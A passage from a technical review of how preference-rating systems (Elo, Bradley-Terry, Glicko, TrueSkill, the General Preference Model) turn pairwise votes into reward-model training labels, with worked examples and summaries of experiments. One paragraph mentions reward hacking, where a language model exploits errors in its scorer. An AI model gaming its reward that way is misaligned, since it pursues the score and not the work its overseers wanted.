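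With more responses, one pair of numbers per response may not be enough to reproduce the win rates. Bertrand and colleagues show that a sum of disc terms can reproduce any win rates strictly between 0 and 100%, and that at most one of those terms gives the responses a consistent order.

### The General Preference Model

Each of these ratings belongs to an item that has already played. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, apply the same formula to new responses by training a network to produce the numbers from the text. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each response k pairs of numbers and scores a comparison by

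$$s(i, j) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(u_{il} v_{jl} - v_{il} u_{jl}\big)$$

The probability that people prefer response i is σ(s). The weights λ depend on the prompt x, so one pair of numbers can matter more for a coding question and another for a poem. If k = 1, λ = 1 and every v is 1, the score becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, as in an ordinary reward model.

GPM processes each response once, so eight responses take eight passes through the network. A preference model that reads two responses together needs 28 passes to compare every pair, or 56 if it reads each pair in both orders.

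Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on artificial cycles. They took responses with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and chose the winners so that the preferences formed cycles. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right, so 63% is close to the ceiling. The test shows that GPM can learn cycles, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences contain them.

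The results on standard reward-model benchmarks are more mixed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark. The ranges cover the different values of k that each group tried.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% |
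| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% |

With the small model, GPM beats Bradley-Terry by a wide margin on RewardBench but only barely on RewardBench 2. With the larger model, it does no better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2. Both benchmarks have fixed right answers, so GPM's gains may come from the extra numbers rather than its ability to represent cycles.

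Huang and colleagues also found that GPM with k = 1 cannot represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. The three responses surround the origin, and any other point can beat only those on one side of the line joining it to the origin, so it fails to beat at least one of them. More pairs of numbers help, but for any fixed k, some cycle is too complicated for the model to also represent an overall winner.

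Their solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward score to GPM's score, much as multidimensional Elo keeps the rating r. With its better setting, it scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma and 71.0% with Llama, both about one percentage point above the best alternative. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead on questions with several equally good answers. The percentages for that category are consistent with a total of 102 questions, so its lead would be one question with each base model.

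The hybrid doesn't cleanly separate order from cycles either. The theory requires the cyclic numbers to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so they probably included some of the ordered signal.

### Training language models on cyclic preferences

Zhang and colleagues used GPM and Bradley-Terry models to train Llama-3-8B, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPM gave the higher raw win rate in all 12 combinations of preference-model size, training method and training round. But the judge tends to rate long answers higher, and the models trained with GPM wrote longer ones, averaging up to 3,249 tokens. When the win rate was corrected for length, GPM's was lower in 10 of the 12 combinations.

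*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from GPM by changing how training uses its scores. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses, and GPM compares each with the other seven on three separate pairs of numbers. The method rescales the three sets of results to the same spread before adding them up, so no single quality can dominate. If the differences between responses start to concentrate in one pair, a monitor reduces that pair's weight.

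The length-corrected win rate was 56.5%, against 41.9% for online training with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, and the answers were shorter. The difference is large, but the rescaling and the monitor changed along with the reward. The gain may come mainly from balancing several qualities, which would help even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid model won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, while Bradley-Terry won 40.9% and GPM won 42.1%. Its training also used a new schedule that emphasised the ordered part early, so the preference model doesn't account for the whole improvement.

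### More to estimate and no best response

The extra numbers add little computation, since a network only needs a slightly larger final layer. The bigger problem is that they take more data to estimate. For nine responses to one prompt, Bradley-Terry estimates eight score gaps, disc ratings use 18 numbers, multidimensional Elo uses at least 27, and a separate win rate for every pair requires 36. The need for more data helps explain why plain Elo beat the several-number system on Tang, Wang and Jin's StarCraft data, even though StarCraft is a standard example of a cyclic game.

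*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes a related argument about reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in whatever scores it. The paper assumes that one score per response is enough and compares a reward model with a method that estimates each pair separately. With K responses, the reward model can combine all K − 1 comparisons involving a response, while the pairwise method has only the votes on each pair. For the same number of labels, the upper bound on error is about √K times as high for the pairwise method, or roughly three times as high with nine responses. GPM's disadvantage should be smaller because it learns from the text of many responses at once.

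A cycle has no best response, so even a perfect model of it can't supply one. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual alternative, a Nash equilibrium. This is a mix of responses, and Munos and colleagues' training method aims for it. For the even cycle, the language model would give A, B and C a third of the time each, a mix that no response beats more than half the time and that a preference label can't express.

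Getting labels from GPM means turning its pairwise scores back into an order. One way, suggested by Zhang and colleagues' training method, is to average each response's score against all the sampled responses. If each response is sampled equally often, that average is the ordered part of the Hodge decomposition, so the even cycle becomes a three-way tie again. If the language model starts producing B more often, A's average rises because A beats B. Training then favours A, which in turn raises C's average. Fixed labels can't follow these changes. For an even cycle, keeping the original votes as labels or leaving the prompt out would be safer than letting the order of the votes determine the winner.

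## When the four systems label different responses

The four systems give almost the same labels when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and never declare a tie. In this design, called a balanced round robin, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their number of wins. Glicko gives the same ranking if all votes fall in one rating period, and Elo comes very close if a project averages Elo ratings over many orderings of the votes. The labels then differ only when two responses have the same or nearly the same number of wins.

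### Why they usually agree

Counting wins is the accepted way to rank a balanced sports tournament, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents Bradley-Terry as a natural extension to uneven schedules. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if every pair of responses has the same number of votes. Giving every response the same number of votes is not enough, and *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) uses separate terms for the two conditions. In a Swiss tournament, everyone plays the same number of games but against different opponents, so only the weaker condition is met.

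Elo's case takes a short calculation. Suppose there are m responses and one vote on each pair. While the ratings are close, a lead of G points raises the expected score by about G/695. Averaged over all possible orders, each of the other votes comes before a given vote half the time. Adding up the corrections gives an average rating of about

$$\bar R_i \approx 1500 + \frac{K}{2}\,d_i\left(1 - \frac{(m-2)K}{1390}\right)$$

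where dᵢ is response i's wins minus its losses. Nothing else about the response appears in the formula, so the averaged ratings follow the order of wins. The approximation works while (m − 2)K is small compared with 1390.

Averaging Elo over a sample of the possible orders leaves some noise. *FaST* (2025), which compares 15 approaches to personalising a language model, averages Elo over 25 shuffles with K = 16. By Szczecinski's formula, the gap between two settled ratings varies by about 53 points from one order to another, so an average over 25 shuffles is uncertain by about 11 points. Daynauth and colleagues twice averaged Elo over 10,000 shuffles of their balanced data, with K = 25, and two models swapped places between the two averages. The remaining uncertainty should be less than one point, so the two models probably had almost equal ratings.

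Glicko's agreement depends on using a single rating period. The chess site Lichess rates games one at a time, according to *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, and if a project did the same, its ratings would depend on the order of the votes. With a single period, the project has to recalculate from all the votes whenever a new one arrives. The English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) lists this as a practical difference from Elo, which lets people work out rating changes game by game.

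TrueSkill has no such guarantee, because it processes votes in sequence and uses the normal curve.

### Four responses and six votes

Suppose annotators cast one vote on each pair of four responses. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B have two wins each, while C and D have one each. The table compares two orders of the votes. The first is A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, B–D, D–A, and the second runs through the same votes from last to first. Elo uses K = 32, and the other systems use their usual starting values.

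| System | A | B | C | D | Label, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, any order | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.55 | Tied at both ends |
| Glicko, one period | 1600 | 1600 | 1400 | 1400 | Tied at both ends |
| Elo, first order | 1512.4 | 1515.2 | 1486.1 | 1486.3 | B over C |
| Elo, reverse order | 1518.2 | 1515.2 | 1483.3 | 1483.3 | A over C |
| TrueSkill, first order | 24.1 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 22.6 | B over C |
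| TrueSkill, reverse order | 30.7 | 29.1 | 22.6 | 22.3 | A over D |

The Bradley-Terry scores give A a 50% chance of beating B and a 75% chance of beating each of C and D. These add up to two expected wins, which is A's actual number of wins.

In the first Elo order, A's loss to D comes last, when A is 64 points ahead of D, so it costs A 18.9 points. In the reverse order the same loss comes first and costs only 16. A's win over B then comes last, when B is 32 points ahead, and earns A 17.5 points. (C finishes last in the reverse order too, but by only 0.03 points.)

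Reversing the order of the votes roughly flips the sign of the Elo gap between A and B, whatever the original order. The gap never gets much above 5 points, and averaging over all 720 orders reduces it to about 0.01 points. An extra win is worth about 30 points here, so the order decides only which of two tied responses comes first. Vote order can matter more when a pair has several votes. In the earlier five-vote example, it could make Elo with K = 64 reverse a 3–2 majority.

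TrueSkill also switches its chosen response from B to A when the order reverses, but it changes the rejected response too. Its second label, A over D, contradicts the only vote on that pair.

When Bradley-Terry gives responses the same score, the project has to choose between them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese language model project handled similar ties after a judge model scored four responses to each prompt. The project used a fixed random seed to pick one chosen response from those with the top score and up to two rejected responses from those with the bottom score. Here, that rule could give either A over C and A over D, which contradicts a vote, or B over C and B over D, which does not.

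Elo also breaks the tie, based on the arbitrary order of the votes, but the resulting label doesn't show that there was a tie.

### What breaks the agreement

| Condition | Systems affected | Direction of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Few votes per response | Bradley-Terry without a prior; Glicko and TrueSkill with a wide starting uncertainty | A response that won its only comparison can rise to the top |
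| Unequal numbers of votes | Elo | Responses with more votes move further from the middle |
| Opponents of unequal strength | Glicko in one period; Elo with a very small K | Responses that met weak opponents rank too high |
| Narrow margins | Elo, TrueSkill and Glicko with several periods | Recent winners rank higher |
| Cycles | Elo, TrueSkill and Glicko with several periods | Recent winners rank higher, where Bradley-Terry would give a tie if every pair had equal votes |
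| Ranking by a lower bound | Glicko and TrueSkill | Responses with few votes are less likely to be chosen and more likely to be rejected |
| Ties | Any system that drops them | Responses that tie often and rarely lose rise |

The systems can disagree when responses face opponents of unequal strength, even if every response appears in the same number of votes. Suppose annotators cast ten votes on each of four pairs. A beats both B and C by 6–4, B and C both beat D by 9–1, and nobody compares A with D or B with C. Each response then appears in 20 votes. B and C have 13 wins each, A has 12 and D has 2.

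Glicko with a single rating period ranks the responses by their wins, with B and C at 1640 and A at 1594. Bradley-Terry matches all four results exactly and puts A first, 0.41 above B and C, because half of B's and C's votes were against the weak response D. A project that keeps the best and worst responses would label A as better than D with Bradley-Terry, but B or C as better than D with Glicko. The Bradley-Terry label has better support because most annotators preferred A to both B and C.

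Narrow margins and cycles often occur together. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and deduction. Elo, the Copeland score and ranked pairs put all eight in the same order. Random samples as large as the full dataset contained an average of 0.047 cycles, compared with 2.048 in samples of 1,000 games, so most of the cycles came from having too few games. Even in the full-size samples, the models in second and third place, only two Elo points apart, sometimes swapped.

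Cycles are more common when the competitors are closely matched. *Close and Sort* (2026) analyses 3,600 sets of votes by language-model judges on groups matched for ability. Three-way majority cycles appeared in 34.7% of the sets, and the rate ranged from 22% to 41% across nine levels of ability. Several responses sampled from one language model may well be as closely matched, so anyone who compares them should expect some cycles.

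*CLEME2.0* (2024), a paper on evaluating grammar correction, notes that TrueSkill users usually rank by a lower bound. A team that switches from Elo to TrueSkill can easily adopt this practice by accident, and so change both the rating system and the ranking rule. To measure the effect of the rating system alone, the team has to compare the means as well.

Bradley-Terry and single-period Glicko still agree when there are ties, provided both count a tie as half a win. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows this convention, which comes from Chatbot Arena. Halpern and colleagues note that their Borda theorem still holds in that case, so in a balanced round robin, responses are ranked by wins plus half the ties.

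### Four ways to turn ratings into labels

How much a disagreement matters also depends on how the project makes its labels. The next table shows the results of four labeling methods on the four-response example. The second number in each cell is the number of labels that contradict the vote on their pair. Where Bradley-Terry gives a tie, the project makes no label.

| Recipe | Elo, first order | Elo, reverse order | Bradley-Terry |
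|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 label, 0 contradict | 1 label, 0 contradict | No label |
| Every pair, in rating order | 6 labels, 3 contradict | 6 labels, 2 contradict | 4 labels, 1 contradicts |
| Only pairs at least 10 Elo points apart | 4 labels, 1 contradicts | 4 labels, 1 contradicts | 4 labels, 1 contradicts |
| Judged pairs, labelled by their votes | 6 labels, 0 contradict | 6 labels, 0 contradict | 6 labels, 0 contradict |

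Labelling every pair in rating order allows the most labels to contradict annotators' votes. In the first Elo order, half the labels contradict an annotator. This method also labels pairs that nobody judged, and those labels can't be checked against a vote.

The best-against-worst recipe makes one label per prompt, so it has fewer chances to contradict a vote. But when it does, as in TrueSkill's A over D, the prompt has no other label to offset the mistake. It is also a poor choice when responses tie for first, because the label then depends on how the system breaks the tie.

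A 10-point margin removes the pairs on which the systems disagree. Elo in either order then gives the same four labels as Bradley-Terry: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. The margin keeps A over D, even though D beat A, because all the systems rate A well above D. To remove that label, the project would need a second rule that drops any label contradicting the vote on its pair, which would leave three labels.

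The margin also has to be chosen for each system. From the same six votes, the gap between the top two responses and the bottom two is 191 Elo points in the Bradley-Terry fit, 200 in Glicko and about 30 in one pass of Elo. A margin of 100 points would keep four labels with Bradley-Terry or Glicko and none with Elo.

Some recipes for choosing training pairs depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses a reward model to score the responses to each prompt, then selects seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. The researchers made a separate training set from each of the 21 possible pairs. If a project used ratings instead of reward-model scores, two rating systems that gave the same order but different spacing could select different responses.

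Labelling only judged pairs, and using their votes, is the only method that never lets a rating override a direct judgment, but it also keeps every mistaken vote. D's win over A may be a misclick, since the other five votes all fit the order A, B, C, D. When each pair has a single vote, the other votes can be better evidence about a pair than its own vote, though this is harder to argue when ten people have judged the pair.

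A knockout tournament mixes direct and implied labels. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, uses one to make training data for its reward model. It gives the number of labels from n responses as (n/2) log₂ n. For eight responses that is 12 labels, although a knockout has only seven matches. Assuming that each winner would also beat every response the loser had already beaten gives the same total.

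In the four-response example, this assumption fails however the project draws the bracket. If A meets B and C meets D in the first round, A beats C in the final. If A meets C and B meets D, A beats B in the final. Both brackets imply the label A over D. If A meets D and B meets C, B beats D in the final and the implied label is B over A. Each implied label contradicts the vote that annotators would have cast. The knockout saves comparisons by skipping the ones that would have revealed the cycles.

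### Checking for labels that flip

A project can measure how much the choice of system matters in its own data before training anything:

1. Refit the same votes with each system, using the same treatment of ties. Average Elo and TrueSkill over many shuffles, put all of Glicko's votes in one period, and rank by the mean.
2. Make labels from each set of ratings with the project's own recipe. Count how many reverse between systems, and count new or missing ties separately.
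3. Inspect the pairs that flipped, starting with the votes on the pair itself.
4. Keep, soften or drop each of those labels.

If no labels change, a reward model trained only on labels gets the same data from every system. This doesn't apply when the ratings themselves are the training target.

If a response has never lost, the Bradley-Terry fit in the first step needs a prior, such as a small number of pseudo-games on every pair. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) cites a proof that adding pseudo-games leaves the ranking unchanged whenever the model can be fitted without them.

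Running Elo repeatedly over one order of the votes is a poor substitute for shuffling them. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats Elo until every update in a pass is smaller than 0.01 points, or for at most 100 passes. With the paper's K of 32, an update is that small only if Elo gave the actual result a probability above 99.97%. The process will therefore usually stop at the 100-pass limit, and the order of votes in the last pass will still affect the ratings.

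To get a baseline for the number of flipped labels, a project that normally runs Elo once should also run it on a second shuffle of the same votes. If 4% of labels flip between Elo and Bradley-Terry, and 4% also flip between the two Elo runs, vote order could account for the disagreement, and averaging over more shuffles might remove most of it.

A project can also check how many votes a label depends on. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) tests whether removing a small fraction of the votes reverses the Bradley-Terry order of two models. Its method estimates which votes have the most influence, removes them and refits. For a single prompt, a project can just remove each vote in turn. In the ten-annotator example, the fit to all 30 votes puts B above A. Removing one of the four votes for B over A produces a tie, and removing a second puts A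 first.

The share of prompts with a cycle is another useful check, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Liu and colleagues found cycles in 5% to 9% of cases when language-model judges compared four responses per prompt. A low rate doesn't prove that the judge is good, because a judge can also form fewer cycles by making fewer decisive votes. When Liu and colleagues told one judge to declare a tie whenever it was unsure, cycles fell from 6.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 85.7% to 76.8%.

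If many labels flip, the project can hold back some votes and test which system predicts them best. In simulations by Tang, Wang and Jin, the systems that predicted results more accurately also put more pairs in the right order. The held-back votes should cover all kinds of pairs.

When the rating systems label a pair differently, the annotators' votes on that pair are the best guide to its label. If the votes clearly favour one response, the project should keep that label even if a rating system reverses it. If many annotators disagree, a soft label can record the split. If there are no direct votes on the pair, the project should collect some or drop the pair.

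A single vote that conflicts with the rest of the record is the hardest case. Liu and colleagues argue that dropping such a vote is safer than reversing it, because reversal treats an uncertain judgment as confident evidence for the opposite. But dropping the vote from the fit can still produce a label that reverses it. In the four-response example, removing D's win over A leaves the order A, B, C, D, so a recipe that labels the best response over the worst would produce A over D. To avoid this, the project also has to leave the A–D pair out of the training data.

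In the rest of that example, the check keeps A over C, B over C and B over D, where every system agrees with the vote. The A–B and C–D pairs have one vote each and no stable order in the ratings. The project could keep those two votes as labels or soften them towards 50%, but it shouldn't let the order of the votes reverse them.

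## What training experiments show

Changing the rating system could change the preference labels, the accuracy of a reward model trained on them, or the behaviour of the language model trained with that reward model. An effect on one may not carry over to the next. No experiment published up to December 2026 appears to have compared rating systems on all three using the same set of human judgments. The closest ones use language models as judges, or vary something related, such as the tournament format or the loss function.

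### One judge, eight ways of combining its verdicts

In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with GRPO. For each query the model wrote a group of responses, a larger model (Qwen3-32B) compared every pair, and a formula turned the results into rewards.

They were mainly interested in cycles, which were least common with GPT-5.2 as the judge (5.0% of four-response groups) and reached 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their own method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), assumes that cycles come mostly from random judging errors. It looks for an order that contradicts few of the results:

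1. If a response has no losses among those still unplaced, put it in the highest free position.
2. If a response has no wins among those still unplaced, put it in the lowest free position.
3. If there is neither, take the response with the most wins minus losses and put it in the highest free position.
4. Once every response has a place, discard the results that contradict the order. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

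In the earlier four-response example, where A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A, no response is undefeated or winless. TCR therefore starts with A or B, which tie for the most wins. If it picks A, it discards D's win over A and gives rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If it picks B, it discards A's win over B and puts B first. The program's tie-breaking rule determines which response gets the highest reward, much as the order of votes does in Elo.

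Liu and colleagues trained the model five times with each formula and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across runs.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| Reverse a random result in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett-Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
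| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Remove a random result in each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Leaving out Rank Centrality, most gaps between formulas are within about one standard deviation. A t-test on the reported figures gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between TCR and the win rate, before any correction for testing several methods. With five runs per method, such an experiment can reliably detect only gaps of about two points or more.

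There is some evidence that TCR's advantage is real. Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a different algorithm, and repeated the main experiment with four judge prompts. TCR scored higher on Arena-Hard than both Elo and the win rate in all six comparisons. Elo scored higher than the win rate in four of the six and lower in the other two.

Having the judge compare responses mattered more than how the researchers combined those comparisons. When the judge instead rated each response from 1 to 10, the 14B model scored 48.4, no better than before training.

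### Why the formulas give such similar rewards

When a group has no cycles or ties, its results form a complete order, so four responses have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The win rate, HodgeRank and TCR all space the rewards evenly, and GRPO's rescaling makes the three methods' rewards identical. Elo's rewards are close to these because Liu and colleagues run it over the results up to 100 times. On a scale from −1 to 1, Elo gives the two middle responses about 0.31 and −0.31, instead of 0.33 and −0.33.

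With the main experiment's prompt, the judge produced cycles in 6.7% of four-response groups on a benchmark. Larger groups contain more cycles, but these four formulas probably gave similar results for many of the groups in training.

HodgeRank and the win rate should agree in a full round robin, even when there are cycles. HodgeRank's score for a response is then its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. If a tie counts as half a win, rescaling this score gives the same reward as the win rate. Yet the HodgeRank version scored 0.9 points higher, so either the two versions handled ties differently or the gap is noise.

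The test of judge prompts also suggests that the scores are noisy. It includes what appears to be a repeat of the main experiment, with the same model, judge and prompt, but the win rate, Elo and TCR scored 50.6, 51.0 and 51.8, each about a point lower than before.

Plackett-Luce, a model for rankings, is the same as Bradley-Terry when each comparison has only two items. The printed algorithm has no prior, so it has no finite answer for a group without a cycle. The rewards then depend on when the program stops and how it handles a response with no wins, whose score would be the logarithm of zero. Plackett-Luce's result of 51.5 is therefore not a fair test of a Bradley-Terry fit with a prior. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, avoids this problem with a ridge penalty. It fits scores to as few as 20 of the 28 possible comparisons among eight attempts,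 but does not compare them with another rating system's scores.

Rank Centrality scores responses using a random walk that should move from losers to winners. In the algorithm Liu and colleagues published, the walk moves from winners to losers, which would give the worst responses the highest rewards. If their code did the same, the score of 49.9 is a result of this mistake and doesn't measure how well Rank Centrality works.

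### Larger gaps on other tests

Elo and the win rate differed more on two other benchmarks. MT-Bench tests conversations of two turns, and WritingBench tests writing.

| Test | Win rate, 14B | Elo, 14B | Win rate, 8B | Elo, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.31 ± 0.10 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 6.79 ± 0.11 | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 6.63 ± 0.22 |
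| WritingBench | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.32 ± 0.04 | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.19 ± 0.07 |

With both models, training on Elo led to higher scores on the first turn of MT-Bench, while training on the win rate led to higher scores on WritingBench. The differences were larger than the variation between runs would explain, so the formula may have changed what the models learned without making them better or worse overall. The reason is unclear, since the two formulas should produce similar rewards. One possible cause is how they treat ties, which made up about 8% of the judge's comparisons on the benchmark.

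The experiment with judge prompts also shows that the judge's accuracy is only loosely connected to how well the trained models perform. The most cautious prompt made the judge about nine percentage points less accurate than the main prompt did, but the models trained with it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, at 51.6 for the win rate and 52.0 for Elo.

None of these runs used preference labels. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues scored 16 responses to each query, labelled the best as chosen and the worst as rejected, and trained on the labels with DPO. The trained model scored 48.8 ± 0.5 and the original model 49.2 ± 0.6. If training on the labels had no measurable effect, this set-up could hardly detect the effect of reversing a few of them.

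### Tournament formats

Several experiments vary which pairs of responses are compared, rather than how a rating system scores the results. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares Elo ratings with a knockout tournament for picking the best of eight answers to a mathematics problem. The table shows how often the winning answer was correct. With voting, the judge compared each pair eight times and the majority verdict counted.

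| Judge | Knockout | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one verdict per pair | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| 7B, eight verdicts per pair | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| 32B, one verdict per pair | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 32B, eight verdicts per pair | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The paper gives no error bars for these small gaps. Switching to the larger judge adds 1.7 or 1.8 points with either method. The judge may also have mattered more than the method when the researchers trained a model on preference labels. Labels from the 7B judge led to an Arena-Hard score of 53.8 and labels from the 32B judge to 55.4, although the confidence intervals overlap.

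In the same paper, a 7B model trained with Elo ratings as rewards improved steadily on two tests of general knowledge and science. The paper includes no run with another rating system, so this result shows only that Elo ratings can work as rewards.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five tournament formats for training agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. In the round robin, the reward depends on the share of comparisons a response wins. The seeded knockout first compares a standard response, written without random sampling, with every other response, then uses the results to set the bracket so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. For eight responses, the seeded knockout takes 14 comparisons and the round robin takes 28. Models trained with the seeded knockout won 32.5% of test comparisons on average, and those trained with the round robin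 won 32.9%. Swiss and double-elimination formats did worse.

Seeding seems to have been important, since Zhang and colleagues found that random brackets made the rankings less accurate. A project that uses a knockout tournament to save comparisons could therefore lose more accuracy from an unlucky draw than from its choice of rating formula.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long answers, found a much larger difference. Training with rewards from three tournaments per query led to a score of 52.28, compared with 46.25 when rewards came from comparing every pair of the eight responses. The tournaments also used fewer judge calls per query, 21 instead of 28. The result is surprising because comparing every pair provides more information about the responses.

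The advantage was much smaller when *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested similar rewards on an image generator. The model trained with tournament rewards beat the original model 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the one trained with pairwise win rates. The standard deviations across seeds were 5.7 and 5.6 points, so the 1.9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Even two tournament formats that make the same selection can lead to different training results. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses tournaments to choose among candidate reward functions for training an agent. At the later of two checkpoints, a Swiss tournament costing $8.48 and a round robin costing $15.40 picked the same top three, but the full training run with the Swiss format ended with better performance. Because the rankings matched, the paper attributes the better performance to differences in the path training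 took rather than to more accurate ranking.

### Human judgments and different training targets

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from human judgments. It compares different training targets on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

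Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues turned each choice into a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), took the three numbers closest together, and rounded their average. They dropped a pair if those three numbers spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero.

This rule can give a different result from a simple majority vote. Votes of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the rule discards the pair, whereas a majority vote would have labelled the first response as chosen. The filtering raised Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88, but much of that rise was automatic because the rule discards pairs whose votes disagree.

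In direct comparisons, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness mark. In early experiments, preference labels made from the difference between two marks worked less well than labels from direct comparisons.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 pairs in the training set. They tried two ways of adding the strength of preference, m, to the usual loss. With Δ as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's,

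$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin version works like UltraFeedback's loss. The weighted version, called scaled Bradley-Terry, gives a "much better" label three times the weight of a "slightly better" one.

| Training target | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness marks | 93.0% |
| Preference labels | 91.5% |
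| Preference labels with a margin | 91.5% |
| Preference labels with a weight | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness marks first, then weighted labels | 93.7% |

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. Given that error, marks and weighted labels performed about equally well. The gain from weighting is more convincing, though the table reports only one figure for each target. Using both kinds of data worked best, which suggests that each contained useful information that the other lacked.

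The difference didn't clearly carry over to the final language models. Wang and colleagues trained three models directly on the preference labels, using DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and weighted losses. The models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with confidence intervals of almost three points either way. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, reached 85.0.

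These results show that a training target can improve a reward model by recording how strong each preference was, even if the order of the responses stays the same. They can't show which rating system is best, because each prompt had only two responses.

### Whether a reward model needs Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If someone uses it to pick the best of many responses, any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leads to the same pick, so the scores don't need to predict how often people prefer one response to another.

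Training experiments have compared the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. The classifier treats each comparison as two examples, a winning response and a losing one, and learns to predict whether a response will win. Its score estimates how often a response beats the opponents it is likely to meet, which is similar to a Borda score.

Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two of Anthropic's datasets. They used an existing reward model instead of human annotators and added errors to its choices. They then trained new reward models on the resulting labels and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses. They measured the improvement with the original reward model.

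The classifiers did better overall. Bradley-Terry was ahead when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster as errors increased. This is a little surprising, because the simulated errors followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly and were most common on close pairs.

Human labels are probably noisier than that threshold. If all the disagreement among OpenAI's labelers came from mistakes, each labeler would be wrong about 16% of the time. A single simulated judge can't represent people who want different things.

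The argument about order is strongest for best-of-500 selection. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the size of the score gaps also matters. Doubling every score keeps the order but has the same effect as doubling β, which sets how strongly training favours high reward.

Sun and colleagues also tested which pairs produce useful labels. For each prompt they scored ten responses, then paired either the middle two or the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses. Comparing responses to different prompts largely fixed this, probably because those responses differed more in quality. Comparisons across prompts helped less when the pairs came from the best and worst responses.

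This result supports keeping only the top and bottom responses. It also suggests that many of the labels that differ between rating systems would have done little to improve the reward model, because they tend to compare responses of similar quality.

### An early attempt with TrueSkill

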